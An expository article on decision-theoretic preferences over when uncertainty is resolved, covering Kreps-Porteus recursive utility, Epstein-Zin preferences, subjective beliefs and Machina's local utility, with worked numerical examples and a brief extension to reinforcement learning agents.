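# Preferences over when uncertainty is resolved, in theory and in learned agents

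## What does it mean to care about when uncertainty is resolved?

In decision theory, a preference over the timing of resolution is a preference about when an agent learns the outcome of a gamble. It is separate from preferences about the gamble's payoffs or their probabilities, and an agent can have it even when learning the outcome sooner would not change anything the agent does. The formal study of such preferences goes back to *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978). Kreps and Porteus described people who distinguish between two gambles only because their uncertainty resolves on different dates. Economists have since used such preferences in models of asset prices, precautionary saving and business cycles, as Ergin and Sarver (2015) note in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*.

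A simple example comes from Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* A person's consumption is certain at date 0 and at date 1. From date 2 it stays for good at either a high level or a low one, and a fair coin decides which. Does the person care whether the toss happens at date 1 or at date 2? To put numbers on it, say consumption is 100 at dates 0 and 1, then 144 for ever after heads or 64 for ever after tails. (The amounts look odd, but they have whole square roots, which keeps the arithmetic further down easy.)

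Drawn as a tree, the early version is a single line from date 0 to date 1, where it forks into a heads branch and a tails branch. The late version is a single line until date 2 and forks there. In both trees, the payments are 100, then 100, then either 144 or 64 with probability one half each, and they arrive on the same dates. The only difference is that between date 1 and date 2, a person in the early tree knows the result and a person in the late tree does not.

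A gamble described by its payoffs, its probabilities and the date at which each part of the uncertainty resolves is called a temporal lottery. The agent picks one at the start and makes no further choices. *Risk and Time*, a set of economics lecture notes, builds temporal lotteries backwards from the last date, where there is an ordinary lottery over payoffs. One date earlier there is a lottery over pairs, each made up of a payoff for that date and a lottery for the next, and so on back to the beginning. The early and late coins have the same payoffs and probabilities, but they are different temporal lotteries. Seen from date 1, the early coin is a half chance of the pair (100, high for good) and a half chance of the pair (100, low for good). The late coin gives one pair with certainty, made up of 100 now and a lottery with a half chance each of high and low.

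Early and late resolution differ only in when the news arrives; the payoffs and their dates are the same. News can also arrive all at once or in parts. Suppose the best of three coin tosses, one a day, replaces the single toss. Under gradual resolution, the person sees each toss, so the chance of high consumption starts at one half, rises to three quarters if the first toss is heads, and falls back to one half if the second is tails. Under one-shot resolution, the person hears only the final result, and the odds are the same. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) illustrates how a preference for early news differs from a preference for news in parts. An anxious student may want the final exam grade as soon as possible, but still prefer to wait for it rather than hear the grade for each question separately.

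### News that helps and news that doesn't

Epstein and colleagues stress that their coin determines consumption, not income, because early news about income is often useful, and wanting useful news needs no special theory to explain it. Information has instrumental value when it improves later choices, and any value it has when it can't improve them is intrinsic.

Ergin and Sarver separate the two with the example of a worker who may get a promotion, and a large raise, some years from now. If she can save or borrow, learning the decision today lets her adjust her spending today. Suppose she earns 100 this year and will earn either 300 or 100 next year, with equal odds. Saving and borrowing carry no interest, and she values each year's consumption by its logarithm. If she hears now, she spends 200 in each year after good news and 100 in each year after bad news. If she must choose this year's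 spending before she hears, she does best to spend about 122, which leaves 278 or 78 for next year. She would give up about 5 percent of her consumption in both years to hear early.

If she instead has no savings and no access to credit, she spends 100 this year whatever she hears, and next year she spends what she earns. The news cannot change her spending, so it has no instrumental value. If she would still give something up to hear it early, or to avoid hearing it, her preference is intrinsic.

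Intrinsic and instrumental preferences are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Ergin and Sarver point out that the worker might be doing something an observer can't see, such as choosing durable goods that suit a richer or a poorer future, or preparing herself mentally. Her preference would then look intrinsic to the observer but actually be instrumental. To call a preference intrinsic, an observer has to rule out hidden uses for the news, and the same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer timing preferences from behaviour.

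### Four ideas from the theory of choice

The standard way to score a gamble is by its *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If utility is the square root of the amount, a gamble that pays 144 or 64 with equal probability scores (12 + 8)/2 = 10, the same as a sure 100. That 100 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and it is below the average payoff of 104 because an agent with this utility function is averse to risk.

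The main assumption behind expected utility is *independence*, which says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so after each is mixed with the same third gamble at the same probability. Dillenberger gives a well-known case where people violate it. Most choose a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000, yet most also choose a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, and nothing otherwise, so independence rules out that combination of choices.

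*Reduction of compound lotteries* means treating a gamble over gambles as the single gamble with the same final probabilities. For example, a 25 percent chance of a ticket that has an 80 percent chance of paying 4,000 reduces to a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

*Dynamic consistency* means that later preferences agree with the plan made earlier. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, define it using two trees that differ only in one later subtree. An agent who prefers the first tree today must also prefer the first tree's version of the subtree on reaching it. The same money amounts show how this can fail. Suppose the game ends with nothing three times in four, and otherwise the player chooses between the sure 3,000 and the 80 percent chance of 4,000. A player with the common preferences who reduces the whole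 game at the start will plan to take the risky option, but will want the sure 3,000 when the choice comes.

Expected utility theory does not by itself require dynamic consistency. The LessWrong post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* explains that the usual axioms start from lotteries and don't specify how a choice made after receiving information should relate to one made before.

Caring about timing conflicts with the reduction assumption. The two coin trees have the same final probabilities, so an agent who reduces everything treats them as the same gamble and can't prefer either. The agents that Kreps and Porteus describe still reduce gambles that resolve on the same date, but they need not reduce gambles that resolve on different dates. *Risk and Time* raises the questions of whether this makes sense when periods are short and how long a period is meant to be. This is a fair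 worry, because the length of a period determines which gambles the agent must reduce.

Preferences can depend on when uncertainty is resolved and still satisfy a form of independence. Ergin and Sarver, for instance, keep independence for the uncertainty that resolves at the first stage. Ignoring timing does not guarantee dynamic consistency, since Kubler and colleagues study preferences that are indifferent to timing by construction and in general violate dynamic consistency.

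### Why discounted expected utility is indifferent

The workhorse model of choice over time is discounted expected utility. The agent adds up the utility of consumption at each date, shrinks later dates by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, and takes the expectation:

V = E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

With a square-root utility function and β = 0.9, high consumption from date 2 on gives utility of 12 per period forever, a discounted total of 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120. Low consumption gives 8 per period, a total of 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80.

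In the early tree, the agent's position at date 1 is worth 10 + 0.9 × 120 = 118 after heads and 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82 after tails. The average is 100, so at date 0 the tree is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.

In the late tree, the agent at date 1 still doesn't know how the coin lands, so what follows is worth the average of 120 and 80, which is 100. The position at date 1 is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, and at date 0 the tree is again worth 100.

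None of this depends on the numbers chosen. Write H and L for the values of the high and low futures from date 2 and c for the fixed consumption before it. The early tree is worth

u(c) + β[½(u(c) + βH) + ½(u(c) + βL)]

and the late tree is worth

u(c) + β[u(c) + β(½H + ½L)].

Both multiply out to u(c) + βu(c) + ½β²(H + L). The same equality holds for any other gamble by the law of iterated expectations, under which the average, taken today, of what the agent will expect tomorrow equals what the agent expects today, however much tomorrow's news reveals. Early news spreads out the possible values at date 1 (118 and 82 instead of a flat 100), but the spread doesn't affect the result of a formula that only averages them.

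Expected utility ignores when uncertainty is resolved even without discounting or adding up utilities across dates. Discounted expected utility also ignores how payoffs at different dates go together, as *Risk and Time* notes. With two dates and no discounting, a coin that gives either 10 then 5 or 5 then 10 scores the same as a coin that gives either 10 twice or 5 twice, though many people would prefer the first coin as a hedge. A utility function defined over the whole stream of payoffs can capture that preference, but it can't capture a preference about timing, because its expectation depends only on the probabilities of the streams, and those are equal in the two coin trees. Kreps and Porteus therefore had to give up the single utility function over payoff streams.

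Kreps and Porteus replaced it with a step-by-step calculation that may apply a curved function to the value of the future before averaging. Applying such a function to 118 and 82 and then averaging the results generally gives a different answer from applying it to their average, 100. They proved that the way the function bends determines whether the agent wants the news early or late.

### From consumers to trained agents

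The agent need not be a person. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) applied timing preferences to sequential decision problems, in which an agent follows a strategy and collects a series of rewards. Computer scientists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each step, the agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ plays the same role as β.

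In this model's version of the coin example, the agent presses one of two buttons at the first step, "early" or "late". Either way the rewards are 10, 10, and then 12 or 8 at every later step. The heads and tails states separate at step 1 after "early" and at step 2 after "late". The agent always sees its own state, so it learns how the coin landed when the states separate.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error, in the standard case to raise the expected return. Expected return is discounted expected utility with rewards in place of utilities, so the same proof applies, and with γ = 0.9 both buttons are worth exactly 100. The standard objective therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer either button. If a trained agent still reliably pressed "early", the cause would have to be something other than the objective, perhaps errors in its value estimates or how it explored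 during training.

A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, such as a reinforcement learning policy or a language model that uses tools. Learned agents need separate treatment because their behaviour can differ from their training objective, whereas a theoretical agent's preferences are defined by its formula.

What does the curved calculation look like, and can something more general replace it? The timing premium is the largest share of all its payoffs that an agent would give up to have every risk resolved at the next step. How large is it when there are hundreds of steps, and would it be rational to give up that much for information one can't use? Can a designer build a preference over when uncertainty is resolved into a reinforcement learning agent? Could an outsider detect that preference in a person, an animal or a trained agent from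 their choices alone?

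## How does recursive expected utility represent a preference over timing?

Kreps and Porteus kept the backward calculation of discounted expected utility, and the expectation in it, but allowed a more general way of combining that expectation with today's consumption:

Vₜ = W(cₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁])

Here cₜ is consumption at date t, Vₜ₊₁ is the value of the position the agent will reach next, and the function W is the aggregator. W must be continuous and must increase with v, the expected value of the future. Economists call preferences of this form recursive expected utility. Discounted expected utility is the case W(c, v) = u(c) + βv, which is linear in v. Whether the agent wants news early or late depends on how W curves in v.

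### The axioms

The agent has a preference over temporal lotteries at each date. The pair (z, h) denotes a payoff z at date t followed by a temporal lottery h that starts at t + 1. Three conditions apply to the preference at each date separately.

The preference must be an ordering, so the agent can compare any two temporal lotteries and its comparisons are transitive. It must be continuous, so a small enough change in payoffs or probabilities can't reverse a strict preference. It must also satisfy a dated version of independence called temporal substitution. If the agent prefers f to g at date t, it must also prefer a 30 percent chance of f to a 30 percent chance of g when the other 70 percent leads to the same third lottery in both cases. The same holds for any other positive probability, but the axiom applies only when the draw that selects the lottery also resolves at date t.

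A fourth condition, dynamic consistency applied to temporal lotteries, connects the dates. For any payoff z, the agent prefers (z, h) to (z, h′) at date t if and only if it prefers h to h′ at t + 1. In this form, the condition also prevents past payoffs from affecting how the agent ranks the future. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, note that the most general version in Kreps and Porteus lets past payoffs affect this ranking, which would allow for habits.

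None of these conditions compares a coin that lands at t with the same coin landing at t + 1, so the agent can prefer either one.

Some theorists reject the substitution axiom even in its dated form. Selten, for instance, takes up Pope's argument that the axiom prevents the model from consistently describing what the agent knows at each stage.

### Why the axioms lead to the formula

At each date t, ordering, continuity and temporal substitution are the usual axioms of expected utility, with pairs (z, h) as the prizes. The agent therefore ranks temporal lotteries at t by the expectation of some function Uₜ(z, h). The same argument at the next date gives a function Uₜ₊₁, and the agent ranks any h by v, the expectation of Uₜ₊₁ under h.

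For a fixed z, consistency means that the agent ranks (z, h) above (z, h′) today if and only if v is higher for h than for h′. If h and h′ have the same v, then (z, h) and (z, h′) have the same value today. Uₜ(z, h) therefore depends on h only through v, and it increases in v. We can write this as Uₜ(z, h) = W(z, v), which is the recursion. We start with an ordinary utility function over payoffs at the last date and repeat this step back to date 0. W can differ from date to date in this argument, so using one W throughout is a further assumption.

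The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who follows the recursion takes an expectation at each date, so their preferences satisfy temporal substitution. Their preferences are also consistent across dates because W increases in v.

A separate consistency axiom isn't always needed. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren point to a second theorem in Kreps and Porteus that needs only ordering, continuity and temporal substitution, provided history doesn't matter. In their own model, they define the agent's later preferences from its current ones. To find how the agent ranks two continuations, they put each one into the same larger tree and ask which resulting tree the agent prefers now.

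Consistency requires W to be increasing, so a higher value tomorrow must give a higher value today. W can still be nonlinear, in which case equal differences between tomorrow's values can become unequal differences between today's.

### The convexity test

Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability p decides between h and h′, whose expected values are v and v′. The agent receives z at date t either way. If the coin lands at t, the agent's position is worth

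pW(z, v) + (1 − p)W(z, v′).

If it lands at t + 1, the agent is still uncertain at t, and what follows has expected value pv + (1 − p)v′. The position is then worth

W(z, pv + (1 − p)v′).

The early value is the average of W at two values of v, while the late value is W at their average. If W is convex in its second argument, v, meaning that W gets steeper as v rises, then the early value is at least as large as the late value by Jensen's inequality, and the agent prefers early resolution. If W is concave in v, the agent prefers late resolution. Conversely, if an agent weakly prefers the early coin for every z, h, h′ and p, the inequality holds at every pair of values, so W is convex in v by definition.

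In an example from Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, an agent gets nothing at date 0 and then either 9 or nothing at date 1, with equal odds. Its value at date 1 is the payoff. If W(z, v) = z + v², the early coin is worth (81 + 0)/2 = 40.5 and the late coin is worth 4.5² = 20.25, so the agent prefers the early coin. If W(z, v) = z + √v, the early coin is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and the late coin is worth √4.5, about 2.12, so it prefers the late one.

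These values are easier to compare as sure amounts paid at date 1. The late coin is worth a sure 4.5 with either aggregator. The early coin is worth a sure 6.36 with the squared aggregator, because 6.36² is about 40.5, but only a sure 2.25 with the square-root aggregator. So an agent who likes early resolution minds a given risk less when it resolves sooner, and an agent who likes late resolution minds it more.

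The curvature of W doesn't depend on which of the permitted scales we use to measure value. The axioms fix each date's value function up to a change of zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and such changes leave a convex W convex. Taking logarithms of V could straighten the curve, but the agent does not rank gambles by the expected logarithm of V.

W might be convex for low values of v and concave for high ones, or its shape might depend on current consumption. An agent with such a W prefers early news about some gambles and late news about others.

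The test also covers trees with many dates. Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, proves that if W is convex at every date, the agent weakly prefers any schedule of news that reveals at least as much by each date. The proof works backward from the last date. It compares two agents with the same preferences and consumption, one better informed than the other, and assumes the result holds from t + 1 on. At date t, Skiadas averages the better-informed agent's value over the cases the other agent can't tell apart. Because W is convex, this average is at least as large as W applied to the better-informed agent's average expectation of future value. By the assumption about t + 1, that average expectation is at least as high as the less-informed agent's expectation. Since W is increasing, the result also holds at t, and repeating the step extends it back to date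 0.

If W is convex, the agent likes complete early news at least as much as gradual news, and gradual news at least as much as waiting for everything at the end. Recursive expected utility therefore can't describe the anxious exam student if she prefers early news about every gamble but would rather wait than get the news in parts. Describing her requires dropping one of the axioms.

### Indifference to timing

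An agent who never cares about timing needs a W that is both convex and concave in v, so W must be a straight line:

W(z, v) = a(z) + b(z)v

Here a and b can depend on current consumption, and b is positive. Putting the formula into itself again and again gives

V₀ = E[a(c₀) + b(c₀)a(c₁) + b(c₀)b(c₁)a(c₂) + …].

Everything inside the brackets is a function of the payoff stream, so a single utility function over streams describes this agent. If b is a constant β, the result is discounted expected utility. If b varies, the agent might discount the future more when it is rich than when it is poor. *Risk and Time* calls these Uzawa preferences. An agent with these preferences is still indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved.

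Recursive utility can also express a dislike of payoffs that rise and fall together, which is easy to confuse with a preference over timing. Skiadas uses three gambles to separate the two. In gamble A, someone tosses a coin every day for ten years and pays 100 dollars or nothing after each toss. In gamble B, a single toss decides whether all the daily payments are 100 dollars or all are nothing. Gamble C is the same as A except that all the tosses happen today, with the payments still spread over ten years.

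Additive utility gives all three gambles the same score, but Skiadas thinks most people would find A less risky than B. But B also settles everything with the first toss, so someone who wants early news has a reason to like it. A choice between A and B can therefore reflect attitudes to both risk and timing. A and C have the same payoffs with the same probabilities and differ only in when the news arrives, so comparing them tests for a timing preference.

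### Epstein–Zin utility

The best-known recursive utility function comes from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. They extended temporal lotteries to an infinite horizon and worked with a recursion that has two parts:

mₜ = (E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α)

Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βmₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The first line turns the uncertain value of the future into a certainty equivalent, m. The second combines m with today's consumption. Both α and ρ are below 1. When ρ is 0, the second line becomes log Uₜ = (1 − β) log cₜ + β log mₜ. As α approaches 0, m approaches a geometric average.

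For gambles that resolve all at once, the parameter α sets relative risk aversion (RRA), which equals 1 − α. With α = 1/2, the agent values an even chance of 144 or 64 forever as much as a sure 100, which matches the earlier result from the square-root function. With α = −1, the certainty equivalent falls to 88.6.

The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and describes choices without risk. If consumption next year becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to consumption this year, an agent with an EIS of 1.5 plans to raise the ratio of next year's consumption to this year's by about 1.5 percent.

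In the standard additive model with power utility, α and ρ are equal, so RRA must equal 1/EIS. As Duffie and Epstein explain, the curvature of one function determines both risk aversion and willingness to substitute consumption over time. An agent who strongly dislikes gambles must therefore strongly dislike predictable changes in consumption, and it's hard to see why these should go together. Recursive utility lets the two vary independently.

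To apply the convexity test, we first need to write the recursion in the Kreps–Porteus form. The expectation in that form is of V, but the expectation here is of U^α. So let V = U^α/α, where dividing by α keeps V increasing in U even when α is negative. Writing x for E[Vₜ₊₁], the aggregator is

W(c, x) = (1/α)[(1 − β)c^ρ + β(αx)^(ρ/α)]^(α/ρ).

This looks unpleasant, but its slope in x is short:

slope = β(m/U)^(ρ − α).

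When x goes up, m goes up. U goes up by a smaller percentage, because part of U comes from today's consumption, which hasn't changed. So m/U rises with x. If ρ is greater than α, the slope rises too and W is convex. If ρ is less than α, the slope falls and W is concave, and if they are equal the slope is just β. The agent therefore prefers early resolution if and only if α < ρ, which is the same as

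RRA > 1/EIS.

Epstein and colleagues state the same condition. (*Risk and Time* has α > ρ, which is the wrong way round.)

An agent with relative risk aversion (RRA) of 2 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1/2 doesn't care when uncertainty is resolved. With the same RRA, it prefers early resolution if its EIS is 1.5 and late resolution if its EIS is 1/4. Someone who fits RRA to choices about insurance and EIS to choices about saving therefore also sets a timing preference, perhaps without meaning to and without looking at any evidence about timing.

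*Risk and Time* raises this as a problem and suggests that solving it may require leaving the Kreps–Porteus form. In Epstein–Zin utility, timing indifference requires setting α equal to ρ, so RRA and EIS can no longer be chosen separately. Kubler and colleagues report that, on general choice spaces, standard models can't combine time consistency, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to timing. For the narrower problem of choosing consumption and a portfolio, they found conditions that make all three possible. They also found that reasonable departures from those conditions can cause surprisingly small failures of time consistency. The conflict may therefore matter less in some applications than the general result suggests, but it remains for a theory of choice over all temporal lotteries.

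An infinite horizon has no last date from which to start the calculation. Epstein and Zin proved that solutions exist for their class of utility functions, but Sargent and Stachurski warn in *Dynamic Programming* (2024) that recursive preferences often don't meet the conditions that traditional methods of computing solutions require.

### A worked example with three dates

Let β = 0.5 and ρ = 0, so that EIS is 1 and the recursion is

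log Uₜ = 0.5 log cₜ + 0.5 log mₜ.

Consumption is 1 at dates 0 and 1, and a fair coin determines whether it is 16 or 1 at date 2. The coin lands at date 1 in the early version and at date 2 in the late version. The value at date 2 equals consumption at that date. Since log 1 is zero, each step back in time means taking a square root.

The first case is α = −1, which means RRA is 2. In the early version, the agent knows the result of the coin toss at date 1, so its value is √16 = 4 after heads and √1 = 1 after tails. With α = −1, the certainty equivalent is one over the average of 1/4 and 1, which is 1.6. The value at date 0 is the square root of 1.6, or 1.265.

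In the late version, the agent at date 1 still faces a gamble between 16 and 1. The certainty equivalent is 1.882, which is one over the average of 1/16 and 1. The value at date 1 is √1.882 = 1.372, and at date 0 it is √1.372 = 1.171.

The agent prefers early resolution, which gives U = 1.265, to late resolution, which gives U = 1.171. Multiplying all consumption by a constant multiplies U by the same constant, so the agent would give up at most a fraction π of its consumption for early resolution, where (1 − π) × 1.265 = 1.171. This gives a timing premium of 7.4 percent.

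| α | RRA | Early | Late | What the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 10 | 1.039 | 1.019 | 1.9% for early resolution |
| −1 | 2 | 1.265 | 1.171 | 7.4% for early resolution |
| near 0 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.581 | 5.1% for late resolution |

The difference comes from when the agent applies its risk aversion. In the early version, it first combines each outcome with its consumption at date 1, which shrinks the gamble from 16 or 1 to 4 or 1, and then applies its risk aversion. In the late version, it applies its risk aversion to the full gamble and then combines the result with consumption. With α near 0, the order makes no difference, because the square root of a geometric average is the geometric average of the square roots. A more risk-averse agent prefers the early version because it shrinks the gamble first, and a less risk-averse agent prefers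 the late version.

In the top row, the agent with RRA of 10 has a much smaller premium for early news than the agent with RRA of 2. The premium in this example peaks at about 7.7 percent, when RRA is a little above 2. As risk aversion grows further, the agent's valuation depends almost entirely on the worst outcome, which is 1 in both versions, so the premium shrinks. More risk aversion can make an indifferent agent prefer early news, but past some point it can also reduce the premium.

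### When the probabilities are the agent's own

Kreps and Porteus assumed that the probabilities are given, as they are for a fair coin. In many decisions they aren't, so an observer has to infer both the agent's beliefs and its preferences from its choices. It is then unclear whether the observer can still distinguish what the agent believes from when it prefers to find out.

Skiadas replaces nested lotteries with pairs, each made up of a consumption plan and a filtration. The plan gives consumption at each date in each possible state of the world, and the filtration lists what the agent will know at each date. For example, two pairs could give a farmer the same consumption in each kind of weather, but only one includes a forecast. An agent prefers early resolution if it prefers the filtration that reveals more when consumption is held fixed.

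Skiadas's basic axiom is event coherence. If the agent prefers one plan to another given that it rains, and also given that it doesn't, then it must prefer that plan before knowing the weather. Skiadas adds conditions that connect the dates, and assumes that the agent uses subjective expected utility to rank plans under which it learns everything at date 1. From these he derives the recursion, with the agent's own probabilities in the expectation. The convexity test works as before. Skiadas also shows that convexity leads to a preference for more information in Duffie and Epstein's earlier continuous-time version of recursive utility.

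He also allows for agents that don't take expectations, such as one that judges every uncertain future by its worst case. The test then compares the worst case of W with W of the worst case. These are always equal because W is increasing, so such an agent is indifferent to timing whatever the curve looks like. The three-date example approaches this limit as risk aversion grows.

The main version of the theory leaves out disappointment, because the value of a position depends on present and future consumption and information, not on what the agent expected earlier. Skiadas sketches an extension in which earlier expectations matter, so the same news can feel worse to someone who expected better.

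Klibanoff and Ozdenoren keep lotteries in the model and add states of the world, about which the agent has its own beliefs. They start with axioms that apply within a single filtration. These include ordering, continuity, temporal substitution and a sure-thing principle, which prevents the parts of the tree that two plans share from affecting the choice between them. The ranking of lotteries must also be the same whichever state occurs. These axioms give a recursion for each filtration, but the utility function, the aggregator and the beliefs can all change from one filtration to the next. This is a serious gap, because learning the state earlier means moving to a different filtration.

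One problem is that an agent's timing preference can depend on information itself, even when that information reveals nothing about payoffs. Suppose an agent uses the squared aggregator if it will learn a payoff-irrelevant state at date 0 and the square-root aggregator if it will learn the state at date 1. The agent then wants an unrelated lottery to resolve early if it learns the state early, and late if it learns the state late.

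In the other example, the agent gets 9 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Utility is the square root of the payoff, so it is 3 or 0, and W(z, v) = z + v². Since W is convex in v, the agent should prefer early resolution. But suppose it gives state 1 a probability of 0.5 when the answer comes early and 0.8 when it comes late. Early resolution is then worth 0.5 × 3² = 4.5, and late resolution is worth (0.8 × 3)² = 5.76, so the agent chooses to wait. With a probability of 0.5 in both cases, waiting would be worth only (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25. A person who stays hopeful until the answer arrives might behave like this, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they like late resolution for its own sake.

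Klibanoff and Ozdenoren rule out these cases with two further axioms. First, if the state doesn't affect payoffs, the agent's choices can't depend on the schedule on which it learns the state. Second, if the agent is indifferent between a bet on some event and a lottery with a given chance of winning, that chance must be the same under every filtration. With both axioms, one set of beliefs and one aggregator at each date apply to all filtrations.

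An experimenter could check the condition on beliefs directly by asking the agent what chance of winning a prize would be as good as a bet on state 1, first if the uncertainty were resolved tomorrow and then if it were resolved next year. If the agent answers 50 percent for tomorrow and 80 percent for next year, a decision to wait is not evidence that W is concave.

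## What does local expected utility add?

Expected utility can hold "locally" in two senses. In the recursive model, it holds at each date, even if no single utility function covers all the dates. It can also hold approximately around each gamble, for an agent who violates independence when gambles are far apart. The second sense matters for timing because an agent who must act before the news arrives can violate independence in this way, and will want the news early.

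### Machina's local utility function

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning 4,000 always adds the same value, whatever the rest of the gamble. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) replaces linearity with smoothness. The value V(F) of a gamble F may curve as its probabilities change, but it can't have jumps or kinks. A smooth curve looks straight from close up, so V is almost linear in the probabilities near any gamble, and a linear function of the probabilities is an expected utility.

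When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the local utility function U(x; F) is the derivative of V with respect to the probability of x, taken at F. If F gives each outcome probability f(x) and another gamble G gives it g(x), then

V(G) − V(F) = Σ U(x; F)[g(x) − f(x)] + error,

where the error shrinks faster than the distance between the two gambles. Karni (1988), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Multivariate Risk Aversion*, uses the same definition for gambles over several goods at once. Adding a constant to U(x; F) makes no difference, because the changes in probability sum to zero.

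The choices between 3,000 and 4,000 that break independence make a good example. Take the smooth formula

V(F) = E[R(x)] + ½s²,

where s is the chance of winning anything at all, and R is 0 for nothing, 0.71 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. The sure 3,000 is worth 1.21 and the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 1.12, so the agent takes the sure thing. The 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.209 and the 20 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.220, so there it takes the longer odds, as most people do.

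Differentiating gives local utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.71 + s for 3,000 and 1 + s for 4,000. Around the sure 3,000, s is 1, so the two prizes have local utilities of 1.71 and 2. The smaller prize has about 86 percent of the utility of the larger one, so the agent won't trade it for an 80 percent chance of the larger one. Around the 25 percent gamble, s is 0.25 and the utilities are 0.96 and 1.25. The ratio falls to 77 percent, so the agent will make that trade. This agent is more averse to risk around better gambles. Machina proposed that pattern as a general hypothesis, and economists call it fanning out because the indifference curves spread out in a diagram.

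A local utility function reliably ranks only small changes around its own gamble. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley, 1993) points out that the function changes when the risk changes a lot. The function from the sure 3,000 would rank the other two gambles in the wrong order, scoring the 25 percent gamble at 0.25 × 1.71 = 0.43 and the 20 percent gamble at 0.2 × 2 = 0.40.

Karni compares distant gambles by moving from one to the other in small steps, valuing each step with the local utility function at that point, and adding up the results. On the straight path from the 25 percent gamble to the 20 percent gamble, s averages 0.225, so the local utilities of the two prizes average 0.935 and 1.225. The total change is 0.2 × 1.225 − 0.25 × 0.935 = 0.01125, which is exactly the difference in V.

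A local tool can give global results because a whole path lowers the agent's value if every step along it does. Machina showed that an agent dislikes every increase in risk, large or small, that leaves the average payoff unchanged, exactly when all its local utility functions are concave. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to gambles over several goods. Karni showed that one agent will accept smaller sure amounts than another in place of any gamble, even when the gamble is part of a larger one, exactly when each of its local utility functions is an increasing concave transformation of the other agent's.

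The smoothness assumption is weakest near sure outcomes. In an experiment Dillenberger describes, Conlisk (1989) shifted the usual options slightly so that each gave some chance of all three prizes. Violations of expected utility became much less common and no longer followed a pattern. This is hard to explain with smooth preferences, because a small shift should barely change people's valuations. People seem to care about certainty itself. Evidence for fanning out is also weaker among gambles with a high chance of the best prize.

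### Preferences that come from having to act first

An agent can have a curved V even if it maximises expected utility. In *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984), the preferences over gambles come from a choice the agent makes before the gamble resolves. If the agent's utility U(x, a) depends on the outcome x and on its action a, the gamble is worth

V(F) = max over a of E_F[U(x, a)].

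The worker who had to set this year's spending before hearing about her promotion was in this position.

Suppose a coin selects gamble F with probability λ and gamble G otherwise. If the coin lands after the agent acts, one action has to serve for both gambles. Whatever action a it picks, it expects

λE_F[U(x, a)] + (1 − λ)E_G[U(x, a)] ≤ λV(F) + (1 − λ)V(G).

The right-hand side is the agent's expected value if the coin lands before it acts, because it can then choose the best action for whichever gamble it faces. V is therefore convex in the probabilities, so the agent never loses by learning the coin's result early. It strictly gains when no single action is best for both gambles.

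When V curves, the agent's ranking of gambles that resolve after it acts can violate independence, but doesn't always. For example, if V is the square of a nonnegative expected utility, it curves but ranks gambles exactly as that expected utility does. The agent's ranking of coins that land before it acts always satisfies independence, because the agent averages over those in the ordinary way.

If V is smooth at F, the local utility function there is U(x, a*(F)), where a*(F) is the best action for F. The agent could keep that action when facing another gamble G, so V(G) is at least E_G[U(x, a*(F))], with equality when G is F. This expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it must be the tangent to V at F. A small change in the odds may shift the best action slightly, but a slight shift near the best action hardly affects expected utility. Where two actions tie and suit different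 outcomes, V has a kink, and each action gives its own local utility function.

The formula for the 3,000 and 4,000 choices could come from a person who can spend effort a planning how to use a prize. The effort reduces their utility by ½a² and adds a if they win anything. Their expected utility is E[R(x)] + as − ½a², so the best effort is a = s, which leaves E[R(x)] + ½s². They spend effort 1 on planning for a sure 3,000 but only 0.2 for a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Someone who saw only which gambles they chose would wrongly conclude that they don't maximise expected utility. Ergin and Sarver raise this problem of hidden actions.

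### A forecasting example

Suppose x is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability of rain is p. A forecaster announces a number a and loses (x − a)². The expected loss is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²,

which is smallest at a = p. Putting a = p back in gives an expected loss of p(1 − p), so V(p) = −p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the forecaster expects to lose 0.25. If they learn the weather before announcing, they lose nothing, so that news is worth 0.25. A report that moves the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, cuts the expected loss to 0.16, so it is worth 0.09. In general, news is worth the variance of the revised probability if it arrives before the announcement, and nothing if it arrives after.

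Certain rain and certain dry weather both have a value of 0, while an even chance of each has a value of −0.25. This violates independence, which requires someone who is indifferent between two gambles to be indifferent between those gambles and any mixture of them.

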